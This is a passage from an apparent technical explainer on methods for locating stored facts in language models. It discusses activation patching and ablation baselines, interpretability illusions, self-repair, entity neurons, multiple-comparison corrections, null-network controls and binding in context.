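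Like attribution scores, ablation needs a reference point. One can set a component's activation to zero, to its average over ordinary text, or to its value on the question about Spain. For both methods, only the last choice isolates what depends on the country. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it, partly because it keeps the model closer to its normal operation.

### Noise or another subject?

Zhang and Nanda repeated the causal tracing experiment with 145 pairs of factual prompts, corrupting the subject either with noise or by swapping it for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. Restoring MLPs at the subject's last token produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL when they used noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable when they swapped subjects. The noise peak was two to five times higher, depending on how many layers they restored together.

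One possible reason is that noise may remove both the landmark's identity and the information that the subject is a landmark, so restoring a component can bring back both. A swap changes the identity but leaves the subject a landmark. Another reason, Zhang and Nanda suspect, is that noise puts the model into states it never encounters in normal use.

Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 Small on prompts that it had to complete with a name. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the model must name the person to whom John then gives some milk. The model answers "Mary" with the help of "name mover" heads, which copy the name they attend to. These heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the names' roles moved their attention to the other name, while adding noise split it between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads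 that guide the name movers gave a score of 1.04 after a swap, but only 0.49 after noise.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, though they don't conclude that results obtained with noise are false. Noise doesn't always exaggerate localisation, since swaps gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

They also found that part of the peak came from restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together, as Meng and colleagues had done. With noise and windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Restoring one layer at a time gave only a weak peak. The layers may work together, or restoring them jointly may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. In either case, the effect comes from restoring the whole window, and the layer at its centre may contribute little.

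### Probability or logit difference?

The choice of measure also affects which token appears to matter. For MLPs in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided by the total for its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

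The last token appears over four times as important as the middle ones when researchers corrupt the prompt by swapping the subject and measure the change in probability. It appears less important when they add noise and measure logit difference instead. The idea that recall takes place mainly at the last token therefore depends partly on how importance is measured.

Probability exaggerates some effects because it isn't linear in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how likely the answer already was. Using probability can also hide components that suppress the answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. When they used probability, they overlooked a head that suppresses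 the right name, but they detected it with logit difference.

As noted earlier, a logit difference removes any push that the two answers share, but not a standing preference for one of them. Suppose that a component adds 3 to "Rome" and 1 to "Madrid" whatever the country. The shared part cancels, which leaves a standing preference of 2 for "Rome". We can write the component's direct push on the logit difference as $b + c(s)$, where $b$ is its standing preference and $c(s)$ is the part that depends on the subject $s$. In the question about Italy, setting the component to zero removes

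$$b + c(\text{Italy}),$$

while copying its activation from the Italy prompt into the Spain prompt adds

$$[b + c(\text{Italy})] - [b + c(\text{Spain})] = c(\text{Italy}) - c(\text{Spain}).$$

In the example, $c$ is zero for both countries. Ablation therefore lowers the logit difference by 2 and makes the component look important for Italy's capital, but patching has no effect. The swap removes the standing preference, while using the logit difference alone does not. Noise is not guaranteed to remove it either, because noise may disrupt a component that behaves the same way for every real country. Researchers who can only ablate should ablate the component in both prompts and subtract the results.

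A patch that damages the model indiscriminately can also raise the logit difference. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer the higher logit, so the damage may lower that logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits of the correct and wrong answers separately.

### A patch can open a pathway that the model doesn't use

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component, since a fact may occupy only part of an activation. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, $h$ is the current activation and $h'$ is the one from the other run, the patched activation is

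$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Researchers can train a direction $v$ so that patching along it changes the answer as desired. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed even when the model doesn't normally use $v$.

They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number. An input $x$ produces three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

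Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and we patch in an input of 5 along a direction that mixes the first two values equally. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be for an input of 5, even though the patch left the third value unchanged. The disconnected first value set the size of the change, and the patch altered the output by making the dormant second value nonzero.

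MLPs leave plenty of room for this to happen. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues trained directions to switch which of two names the model prefers in prompts like the one about Mary and John. They tested each direction on new names and sentences, and compared it with two controls. One removed the part of the direction that later computation ignores, and the other patched the whole activation:

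| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in an MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

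A reduction above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The direction in the residual stream passes both controls, but the one in the MLP doesn't. A stronger direction could even be found after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, so a successful patch of this kind is weak evidence about what the MLP learned.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A patch along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole MLP activation. The MLP may still contain two genuine signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two components that communicate.

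Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that the test for disconnected parts also rejects good directions. When they removed the disconnected part of the third value's direction in the tiny network, patching from 5 into 1 gave only 1.8.

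However, their calculation leaves a vector much shorter than length 1. If we rescale it, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction gives the same result, because a network with a single output has only one direction that matters. We therefore can't use the tiny network to tell whether the test works, and the comparisons in GPT-2 are more informative.

Wu and colleagues object more strongly to the experiments on real models. They consider the 4.2% of switched answers a failure to find anything, since a logit difference can halve without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% reduction in logit difference is large for one component, because several components usually contribute to the same signal. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also switched about 4% of answers by patching in the MLP and 70% by patching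 in the residual stream, so the two groups disagree mainly about what counts as a discovery.

Wu and colleagues point out that, for factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model output the second fact's answer, and many directions could do that. Researchers should train a direction that supposedly stores capitals on many countries and test it on others. They still need the whole-component control, because the misleading direction in GPT-2 Small also worked on new names.

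### Later layers can hide a real contribution

Ablation can also miss a component that matters. In the task with two names, ablating a name mover head causes a backup head, which normally does little, to partly replace its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate by McGrath and colleagues (2023) that such self-repair makes up for about 70% of the lost contribution. If a component adds 2.0 to the logit of "Dublin", ablating it might therefore lower that logit by only 0.6.

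Self-repair usually shrinks the measured effect of an ablation without removing it, but the remaining effect can fall below the threshold for calling a component important. Self-repair can also distort how specific a component looks. Suppose a component matters equally for the capitals of Ireland and Spain, but later layers compensate only in the question about Spain. The component will then look specific to Ireland.

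When ablating a component, researchers can keep later components from compensating by holding them at their activations from the clean run. They can also ablate the component together with its suspected backups. A gap between the ablation's effect and the component's direct logit attribution can also reveal compensation, although it may have other causes.

### Masks that must be necessary, sufficient and specific

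Two studies from 2026 build specificity into the experiment. In June, Elhelo and colleagues published the search described earlier, which looked for separate sets of heads and neurons for each fact in each question format. They trained a mask that selects components, and penalised it unless the selected set met three conditions:

- Necessary: setting the components to zero reduces the right answer to chance level.
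- Sufficient: after meaningless letters replace the subject, copying in the components' activations from the original prompt restores the answer.
- Specific: neither intervention affects the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.

A fourth penalty kept the set small. For formats with fixed options, such as multiple choice, the necessity condition also rewarded a shift towards the wrong options, to guard against masks that merely stop the model from answering in the required form. Elhelo and colleagues trained each mask on five wordings and tested it on two others.

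For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, the sets passed the necessity test. They also recovered 69 to 102% of the accuracy lost by removing the subject, but recovered little for other facts or formats. In Gemma-2-27B, tested on languages and capitals, removing a set lowered accuracy on its target by 10 to 93% and changed accuracy elsewhere by at most 2%. The sets recovered 49 to 100% of the lost accuracy. One exception was the set for filling in blanks about official languages, which also recovered 45% of the accuracy on open questions.

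The search normally prevented two formats from sharing components for the same fact. When Elhelo and colleagues removed this restriction, the neuron sets still overlapped by only about 5%, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers.

These comparisons rule out several simpler explanations. Ablating a component needed for all open questions would also impair recall of other facts in that format. If all formats shared a single store, ablating it would impair recall of the same fact in every format. Ablating a component that always promotes "Paris" should affect the model's answer about France's capital in both open questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences.

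But a component that promotes "Paris" only in open questions could pass these tests. No other country in the data on capitals has the answer "Paris", so the comparison with other facts can't detect such a component. Asking "In which city is the Louvre?" in the same format would help. A set of components that carries the answer without storing it could also pass, because the sufficiency test copies activations that earlier layers have already influenced. Elhelo and colleagues argue that the difference between storing and reading out doesn't affect their conclusion about formats, since a readout specific to one fact must encode which fact it serves. But the difference matters for a claim about where the model links France to Paris.

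The model may also have other routes to the answer, so a set may be necessary only for a particular way of answering. For questions about which country a landmark is in, removing a format's set lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20 to 72% when it answered directly, but by 12 to 30% when it reasoned first.

### Neurons tied to one entity

The strongest positive case for single neurons is the study of "entity cells" that Yona and colleagues published in April 2026. They gave Qwen2.5-7B many prompts about each of 200 subjects, such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. After adjusting for each neuron's usual activity, they ranked neurons by

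$$\frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

which favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently whatever the prompt asks. The top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of subjects, although the search covered all 28.

When Yona and colleagues multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, a normalised measure of recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. This specific effect doesn't quite show that the neuron is necessary, because the intervention reversed the neuron's signal instead of removing it. A signal pointing away from Obama could harm recall more than no signal would.

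The test of switching on the neuron avoids this problem. The matching neuron usually restored the right answer, and another subject's neuron almost never did. Supplying only the average entity vector worked for just 1.8% of questions, so the neuron accounts for nearly all of the recovery. A single neuron worked for 41 of 79 subjects, and using more neurons raised this only to 42.

If such a neuron represents an entity, it should respond to different ways of writing the name. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led the search to the same neuron. The search also found a single neuron for "FBI" and its full form, and another for "Paris" written in several languages and scripts. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 subjects, so further training doesn't seem to disrupt these links much.

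The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Yona and colleagues kept only neurons whose suppression had impaired recall about their own subject, then counted how many could also restore it:

| Model | Neurons that restored recall | Same neuron across forms of a name |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 23 of 37 | 30% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 12 of 33 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 40 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 of 40 | 40% |

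In OLMo-7B, suppressing a neuron also affected the comparison subject, so the impairment was less specific than in Qwen.

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, some neurons may respond to part of a name. The search selected the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, for Japan and the Empire of Japan, and for Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the search read activations at the end of the name. The results for other scripts show that spelling can't be the whole explanation for Paris, but a neuron for "Madrid" may still not distinguish the city from the club. An unrelated subject's neuron is too weak a comparison to test this. A stricter test would switch on the Madrid neuron and ask questions that have different answers for the city and the club.

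## How can the search itself produce a false finding?

Yona and colleagues found their entity cells by scoring every MLP neuron in 28 layers and keeping the highest scorer for each subject. Most storage claims begin with a search like this. The highest of many thousands of scores is partly due to luck, so it would look impressive even if no neuron held the fact. Yona and colleagues then intervened on the neurons they had selected, a test that a neuron selected by luck would probably fail. When the score itself is the evidence, it has to be compared with the highest scores from equally wide searches under the null hypothesis.

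### How many neurons pass by chance

Suppose a researcher looks for a neuron that distinguishes people born in Ireland from people born elsewhere. There are 200 prompts, each about a different person, and half of these people were born in Ireland. For each of the 3,072 neurons in one MLP of GPT-2 Small, the researcher tests whether the average activation differs between the two groups, and accepts the neuron if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Even if no neuron carries information about birthplace, about 154 neurons (0.05 × 3,072) will pass. Searching all 12 layers would raise this to about 1,843.

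The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here a neuron would need a p-value below 0.05/3,072, or about 0.000016, which keeps the chance of even one false pass to at most 5%. The correction is too strict when many neurons behave alike, because testing near-copies adds little to the chance of a false pass. Researchers must also count every test they ran, including those they don't report. A researcher who tried two scoring methods at five token positions has run 30,720 tests, even if the write-up mentions only one combination.

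### Comparing the best with the best

Shuffling avoids both problems as long as each repeat covers everything the researcher tried:

1. Run the full search with the real labels and record the highest score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the labels among the people, so that "born in Ireland" now applies to a random half of them. Run the full search again, including any choice of layer, token position or scoring method, and record the highest score, whichever neuron achieves it.
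3. Repeat the second step $B$ times to get the null scores $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper about false findings in the field, gives the standard formula for the resulting p-value:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Say the best neuron's activation has a correlation of 0.28 with being Irish. If the researcher had picked this neuron in advance, a correlation that strong would have a p-value below 0.0001. But suppose that in 17 of 99 shuffled repeats, some neuron or other reaches 0.28. Then the p-value is 18/100, or 0.18, and the finding is unremarkable. (These numbers are invented, but they are about what we would expect from 3,072 independent neurons and 200 people.)

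The method needs few shuffles. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 19 shuffles can reach 0.05. Estimating a separate p-value for each neuron by shuffling and then applying a Bonferroni correction would take more than 61,000 shuffles.

A null is almost useless if it searches fewer candidates than the real search. Suppose the researcher compares the best of the 3,072 neurons with the best of 100 random directions. If the neurons are no more informative than the random directions, each of the 3,172 candidates is equally likely to have the top score, so the top score will come from a neuron 3,072/3,172, or 97%, of the time.

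### Correcting for luck leaves confounds

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, searched 24,576 sparse autoencoder features for ones that distinguish GPT-2 Small's failures from its successes at completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. At a 5% threshold, over 1,200 features would pass by chance. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 146 passed. The strongest was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes, and its automatic label concerned cryptographic keys.

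The feature responded to the word "keys". In 45 of the 300 prompts, the object that changed hands was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of these, compared with 19 of the other 255. So the feature really was associated with failure, as the correction had indicated. But removing it didn't help, as accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new prompts with other random seeds, "the keys" remained difficult in all five runs, but this feature ranked first in only one.

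The ablation doesn't fully rule out that the feature contributes to failure, because nine others were almost as strongly linked with failure and might have the same effect. It does show why a corrected p-value isn't enough to support a storage claim. For example, a neuron that responds to Irish-sounding names will pass any correction for the number of components tested, even if it stores no specific fact.

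### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Another kind of null test checks whether a method would report the same thing for a network that had learned nothing. The idea became well known through work on saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered for a network's classification of an image. People often judged the resulting maps by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether the maps depend on what the network has learned.

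The first test randomises the network's weights, one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer downwards. The second trains the same architecture on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of the labels. A map that explains what the original network learned should change in both cases. Simple gradient maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however many layers had random weights. In a network trained on shuffled labels, they still highlighted plausible parts of the image. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

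Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to find knowledge neurons. Randomising a network's top layers scrambled the signs of the method's scores almost immediately, but the outline of a bird in the input image remained visible in the map. The method multiplies a gradient by the input, so the shape of the input shows through whatever the gradient is. Dai and colleagues' score likewise multiplies an averaged gradient by a neuron's activation, which favours very active neurons in the ranking.

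The outcome of such a test also depends on the inputs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each image contains several objects but only one determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the checks on these tasks. Something similar could happen with facts. If every prompt contains only one name, a method can point to that name in any network. We need prompts with several names to see whether the method's output depends on what the model has learned.

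### Interpretable features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model described each sampled feature from the text that activated it, and was scored on how well it could use the description to recognise where the feature was active. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest. Scores dropped to about chance only in a further control that gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared.

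The descriptions of features in random networks could be accurate, because a random network gives each word a consistent starting vector, and a feature can respond reliably to one word. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer, while features in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A clear description therefore shows that a feature tracks something in the text, but the model may never have had to learn it.

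Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one test, they edited facts by replacing some of the features active at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo", then checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.72, and one whose feature directions had to stay near their random starting points scored 0.73.

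However, "near" allowed a cosine similarity as low as 0.8, which leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to be learned. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning them seems to help. The frozen version still did fairly well, probably in part because the test trains a mask to choose which of 73,728 features to swap. With that many candidates, some will match a concept by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues point out for a related test.

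### Which null network answers which question?

The dead salmon in the position paper's title is a real one. In 2009, researchers put it in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem, and that researchers should run their whole procedure on systems known to lack the mechanism in question. It lists several such systems and notes that they answer different questions. For storage claims, the questions are roughly these:

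| Null | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture | Would the method report this in a network that has learned nothing? |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The vectors for input tokens | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the network | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
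| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on these particular neurons? |
| Partly trained model | The architecture and earlier learning | Did the result appear only later in training? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network | Would the search do as well with arbitrary labels? |

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment, linear probes read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. A random network preserves enough information about which words are present for a probe to learn that "awful" is negative.

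In a third experiment, which is closer to factual knowledge, the researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, while the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings. So the trained layers do contribute something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. The embeddings are trained too, so the model has learned something about where places are, but mostly in the embeddings, and a researcher probing a late layer might credit that layer instead.

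The paper separates four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

- **Estimation error.** The result would change with a different random seed or data set, or the researcher hasn't corrected for the number of tests.
- **Misspecification.** No explanation of the permitted kind fits well, as when someone looks for a single neuron but the fact involves hundreds.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
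- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** An example is reporting that a probe can read a fact as evidence that the model uses it.

Ordinary statistics can handle the first problem, and null networks can handle much of the fourth. The paper therefore calls correcting dead-salmon results "a low bar" and treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem.

### Several perfect explanations for one behaviour

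*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tested every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly when run alone. Each could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways.

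A better null wouldn't rule out any of the 85 circuits, because they all compute XOR. It would be a mistake to find one and call it the only circuit. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons increased the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to four tasks. Language models learn many tasks, so they might have fewer alternative explanations than a toy network of the same size. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

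*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an even simpler example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Keeping only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does keeping only B or keeping both. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because A and B tie. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. Doing the same with B rules out the explanation that only A matters, so "both" is the only one left that fits.

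If two neurons can each supply "Dublin", a search that rewards small sets will return only one of them. That neuron is sufficient, but it would be false to claim that the fact is stored only there. A larger unit may be easier to identify reliably. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different individual features that occupy much the same subspaces. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test.

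### Testing a circuit against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests for circuits made of attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a given example.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's performance.
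- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters. To find out what removing a useless connection looks like, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those. They use the Bonferroni correction because they test many connections.

Two circuits that researchers had hard-coded into models passed the tests for equivalence, independence and minimality. None of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models passed all three. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. Two circuits in GPT-2 Small, for the task with two names and for choosing a later year, passed none. About half the connections in the year circuit were unnecessary. Passing the equivalence or independence test can be weak evidence, because a circuit passes whenever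 the data don't show a violation, and a small dataset is less likely to show one.

More flexible tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. All four discovered circuits reproduced their model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits, and the two in GPT-2 Small did so even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the whole model. This makes it very unlikely that an arbitrary part of the network would have done as well. But these tests don't correct for the search, because they compare the best circuits from a search with circuits that weren't selected for performance. One could correct for it by shuffling the right answers among the prompts, repeating the search, and comparing the best circuits from the two searches.

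### Fresh data and a fixed plan

Testing the top-scoring neuron on new data is often easier than repeating the search many times. If 154 neurons pass a 5% test by luck, only about eight of them should pass again on an independent set of prompts. If the researcher retests only the best neuron, there is just one new test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

The new data must be independent of the data used in the search, in the way that matters for the claim. If a neuron supposedly tracks birthplaces, the new prompts should be about new people, as they should for a probe. A claim about Ireland's capital is harder to test this way because it concerns a single country, so the held-out set needs both new wordings and new comparison questions, such as other facts with the answer "Dublin".

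Held-out data no longer provide an independent test if the researcher looks at the result, adjusts the method and tries again on the same data. Preregistration guards against this by fixing the components, score, null and threshold in writing before the test. Psychologists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions a study in which research groups analysed the same brain-imaging data to answer the same question and got different results. This protection may matter even more in interpretability, because rerunning an experiment with a different layer or threshold can take minutes, and readers can't count unreported attempts. Exploratory work doesn't need a fixed plan, as long as the researcher tests any findings on data not used in the exploration.

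### When the null is too easy to beat

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that beating a null control can prove little, even when each step uses separate data. The researchers used 60% of their data to train sparse autoencoders on two Pythia models, 20% to match each feature with the next token it was most associated with, and 20% to test the match. They accepted a feature if its token appeared more than four times as often as usual when the feature was active. This criterion rejected all 16 null features, which included random directions and scrambled versions of real features.

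They then removed strongly associated features one at a time and checked whether this harmed predictions of the matching token more than other predictions. It did for 45% of the features they could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about equally active. The association was therefore informative, but most of the accepted features had no specific effect that this test could detect. Later layers may have masked the effect of some features by compensating for their removal.

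Random networks are an especially weak null for a claim about one particular fact, because a network with random weights hasn't learned any English, let alone that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. A neuron that makes "Dublin" more likely after every question about a city will have a much larger effect than anything in the random network, and so will a neuron that keeps sentences grammatical. Beating this null shows that training produced the effect, but not that the neuron stores the fact.

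The ideal control would be a model with the same general abilities that had never learned that Dublin is Ireland's capital. One could train two copies of a model on text that differs only in which city it names as the capital, but this is expensive for a large model. Using a checkpoint from just before the model learned the fact is cheaper, but that checkpoint will also lack other facts.

The option that needs the least compute keeps the trained model and searches for a false fact. If the original search looked for the components that raise "Dublin" most after "The capital of Ireland is", the control looks for those that raise "Lisbon" most after the same words. The model doesn't hold this false fact, so the components found must promote "Lisbon" for some other reason, perhaps because it is a capital. Repeating the search with many other capitals gives a set of best scores to compare with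 the best score for "Dublin". If the score for "Dublin" isn't clearly higher than the others, the search has probably found components that promote capitals in general.

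## Which controls separate a fact stated in the prompt from a raised answer prior?

A fact stated in the prompt is much easier to control for than one learned in training, because a researcher can change it by rewriting the prompt. The best rewrite keeps every word and changes only the fact. The part of a component's response that depends only on the words is then the same for both prompts, so it cancels when we subtract one response from the other.

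### Swapping the owners

Suppose we give a model this prompt: "Ana's keys are in the drawer. Ben's keys are in the car. To find her keys, Ana should look in the". For the control, we swap the owners in the opening sentences: "Ben's keys are in the drawer. Ana's keys are in the car." The final sentence and the order of "drawer" and "car" stay the same, but the right answer changes from "drawer" to "car".

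Suppose also that only four attention heads contribute to these two logits. All the numbers are invented:

| Head | Ana's in the drawer: "drawer" | Ana's in the drawer: "car" | Ana's in the car: "drawer" | Ana's in the car: "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| B | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 5.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.9 |

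The model gets both prompts right. A head's push is what it adds to "drawer" minus what it adds to "car", and its owner-swap score is the difference between its pushes in the two prompts:

| Head | Push when Ana's are in the drawer | Push when Ana's are in the car | Owner-swap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 − 1.6 = 1.0 | 2.6 − 1.6 = 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 2.4 − 0.0 = 2.4 | 0.0 − 2.4 = −2.4 | 4.8 |
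| C | 0.6 − 0.0 = 0.6 | 0.0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 0.0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 0.0 |

In the original prompt, head A adds more to "drawer" than any other head does, and its logit difference is positive. But it favours "drawer" just as much when Ana's keys are in the car, so it only raises the answer prior, as a relation head does. Head B favours whichever location the prompt states. A researcher who looked only at the original prompt could easily conclude that head A contains the location of Ana's keys.

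The wording of the question matters too. If the prompt ended with "Ana's keys are in the", the model could find that phrase earlier in the prompt and copy the word after it. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) avoids questions that allow this kind of matching, because a model can answer them without representing who is related to what.

### Reversing the sentences

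Head C also has a positive score, but it doesn't respond to the location of the keys. It favours "drawer" when Ana's sentence comes first and "car" when it comes second. Swapping the owners changed both the fact and the order of the names, so it can't distinguish head C from head B. To separate them, we also need both prompts with their opening sentences reversed:

| Head | Ana drawer, Ben car | Ben drawer, Ana car | Ben car, Ana drawer | Ana car, Ben drawer |
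|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.4 | −2.4 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.7 | −2.3 | 3.1 | −0.5 |

Any set of four pushes can be split into four parts. Let $F$ be 1 if Ana's keys are in the drawer and −1 if they are in the car, and let $P$ be 1 if Ana's sentence comes first and −1 if it comes second. Then

$$\text{push} = b + fF + pP + qFP.$$

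Here $b$ is a fixed preference for "drawer", $f$ depends on the fact, and $p$ depends on whether Ana comes first. The product $FP$ is 1 exactly when "drawer" comes before "car", so $q$ measures the effect of that order. The owner-swap score is $2f + 2p$ in the original order and $2f - 2p$ in the reversed order. Averaging the two scores leaves $2f$, which is 4.8 for head B and zero for the other three.

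We still can't tell from the average which of two facts head B responds to, because swapping the owners moves Ben's keys as well as Ana's. We could add a third person, Cara, whose keys are on the shelf, and swap Ana with Cara while Ben's keys stay in the car.

We also can't tell from the average whether head B stores the fact or just copies "drawer" from an earlier token. To find out what an activation contains, we need to copy it into another prompt and see which answer the model gives.

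### How models link an owner to a place

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked where Bob lives, the model should answer "Bangkok". They proposed that the model attaches the same label, or binding ID, to "Alice" and "France" and a different one to "Bob" and "Thailand", then answers by finding the country whose label matches the person's.

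They tested whether these labels are vectors that the model adds to its activations. If so, the activation for country $a$ in pair $k$ is roughly

$$f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

where $f_A(a)$ represents the country and $b_A(k)$ is the label. Averaging over many prompts and subtracting the average for one pair from that for the other leaves the difference between the labels. Feng and Steinhardt used this difference to exchange the labels of the two countries in LLaMA-30B, then did the same for the two people. These are the accuracies for questions about the first person:

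| Labels exchanged | Estimated label vectors | Random vectors of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

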